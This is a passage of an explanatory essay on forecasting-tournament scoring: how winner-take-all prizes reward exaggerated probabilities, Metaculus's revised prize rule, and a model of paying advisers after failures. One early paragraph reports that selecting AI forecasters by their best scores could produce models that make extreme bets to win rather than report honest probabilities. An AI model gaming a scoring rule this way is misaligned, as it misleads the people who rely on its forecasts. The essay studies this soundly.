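Paleka and colleagues warn that hundreds of questions may still amount to a few large bets. Suppose a test set in September 2024 has 100 questions about American policy in 2025. Each event has a 90% chance if one party wins the presidential election and a 10% chance if the other does, and the parties are equally likely to win. An honest forecaster says 50% and has a Brier score of 0.25. A forecaster who assumes the first party will win says 90% and scores 0.09 if it does, but 0.73 if it doesn't. The second forecaster has a worse expected score, 0.41, but beats the honest one half the time.

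A developer might unintentionally create such a forecaster by keeping whichever version scored best. In 2025, Paleka and colleagues thought it unclear whether AI forecasters behaved this way. They recommend testing forecasters from several starting dates, so that one lucky guess about an election can't determine the whole result.

### Why organisers still offer prizes

Paying every forecaster according to a proper score would avoid most of these problems, but Witkowski and colleagues note that this is rare outside laboratories. One large prize attracts more attention than many small payments. They doubt that Netflix's contest to predict film ratings would have received as much publicity without its $1 million prize. A single payment is also cheaper to administer and sometimes legally simpler.

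Metaculus considered dividing prize money in direct proportion to total scores, which would have removed the reward for large swings that comes from squaring. In tests on past tournaments, that method gave everyone a very small share, and Metaculus wanted to reward the best forecasters more, according to Sylvain's *New Tournament Scoring*. Under the previous rule, though, one forecaster sometimes took more than 90% of the money, which discouraged those who fell behind early. On average, the best forecaster would have received 21% under the new rule, down from 41% under the old one.

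The best rule therefore depends on what the organiser wants. If the organiser wants to average forecasts from hundreds of entrants, some exaggeration may do little harm and can even improve a simple average. Witkowski and colleagues reply that more advanced ways of combining forecasts usually beat simple averages and can benefit from honest reports. Exaggeration does more harm if the organiser wants to rely on the winner's own probabilities. For a contest with many independent questions, Metaculus's rule seems a reasonable compromise because it keeps substantial prizes for the best forecasters without choosing them by lottery.

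### Paying advisers for failure

Contest rules don't help an organisation whose adviser is worried about reputation. An engineer's reputation may suffer if a new technology they recommend fails, but nobody sees the value of a good project the engineer never proposed. The adviser then recommends too few risky projects, as in Lukyanov and Vlasova's model of reputational conservatism.

*Paying for Failure in Expert Advice* (Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich, 2025) shows that paying an adviser after a failure is cheaper than the more obvious remedy, a bonus for success. Suppose the adviser's confidence in a project is equally likely to be anywhere from 25% to 75%, and the organisation wants to hear about every project with at least a 50% chance of success. Suppose also that an adviser with exactly 50% confidence needs an extra $1,000 in expected pay to make up for the risk to her reputation.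 Paying her $2,000 only after a success would provide this, as would paying her $2,000 only after a failure.

The costs differ because the adviser also recommends projects that she is more confident about. The recommended projects succeed 62.5% of the time on average, so the success bonus costs $1,250 per recommendation and the failure payment costs $750. Much of the success bonus goes to projects that the adviser would have recommended anyway. In general, if an adviser with confidence c needs extra expected pay of D, the cheapest payment is

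D/(1 − c)

after a failure and nothing otherwise. This result doesn't depend on the adviser disliking risk. The payment needn't be cash either, since a promise not to dismiss or demote someone over a failed project could have the same effect.

Lukyanov and colleagues also find that the organisation should never remove the adviser's caution completely. The last projects it would gain are barely worth having, but encouraging them would require higher payments after every failure. If the organisation can't pay enough after failures, perhaps because other employees would object, it should pay as much as it can and add a bonus for success.

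Reviewing projects before they start can reduce the payments needed, provided the review is confidential. If outsiders learn that reviewers rejected a project, the adviser's reputation suffers as much as it would from a failure. The damage is smaller when outsiders can't distinguish a rejected project from one she never recommended.

The argument assumes that the adviser wants good projects to succeed and doesn't know her own ability. An adviser who knows she is able might recommend too many risky projects to prove it, and payments after failure would make that worse. Such payments would also work poorly for Morris's biased adviser, who already recommends buying regardless of the evidence. The model also leaves out effort, so it doesn't address whether an adviser protected from the consequences of failure would examine projects less carefully.
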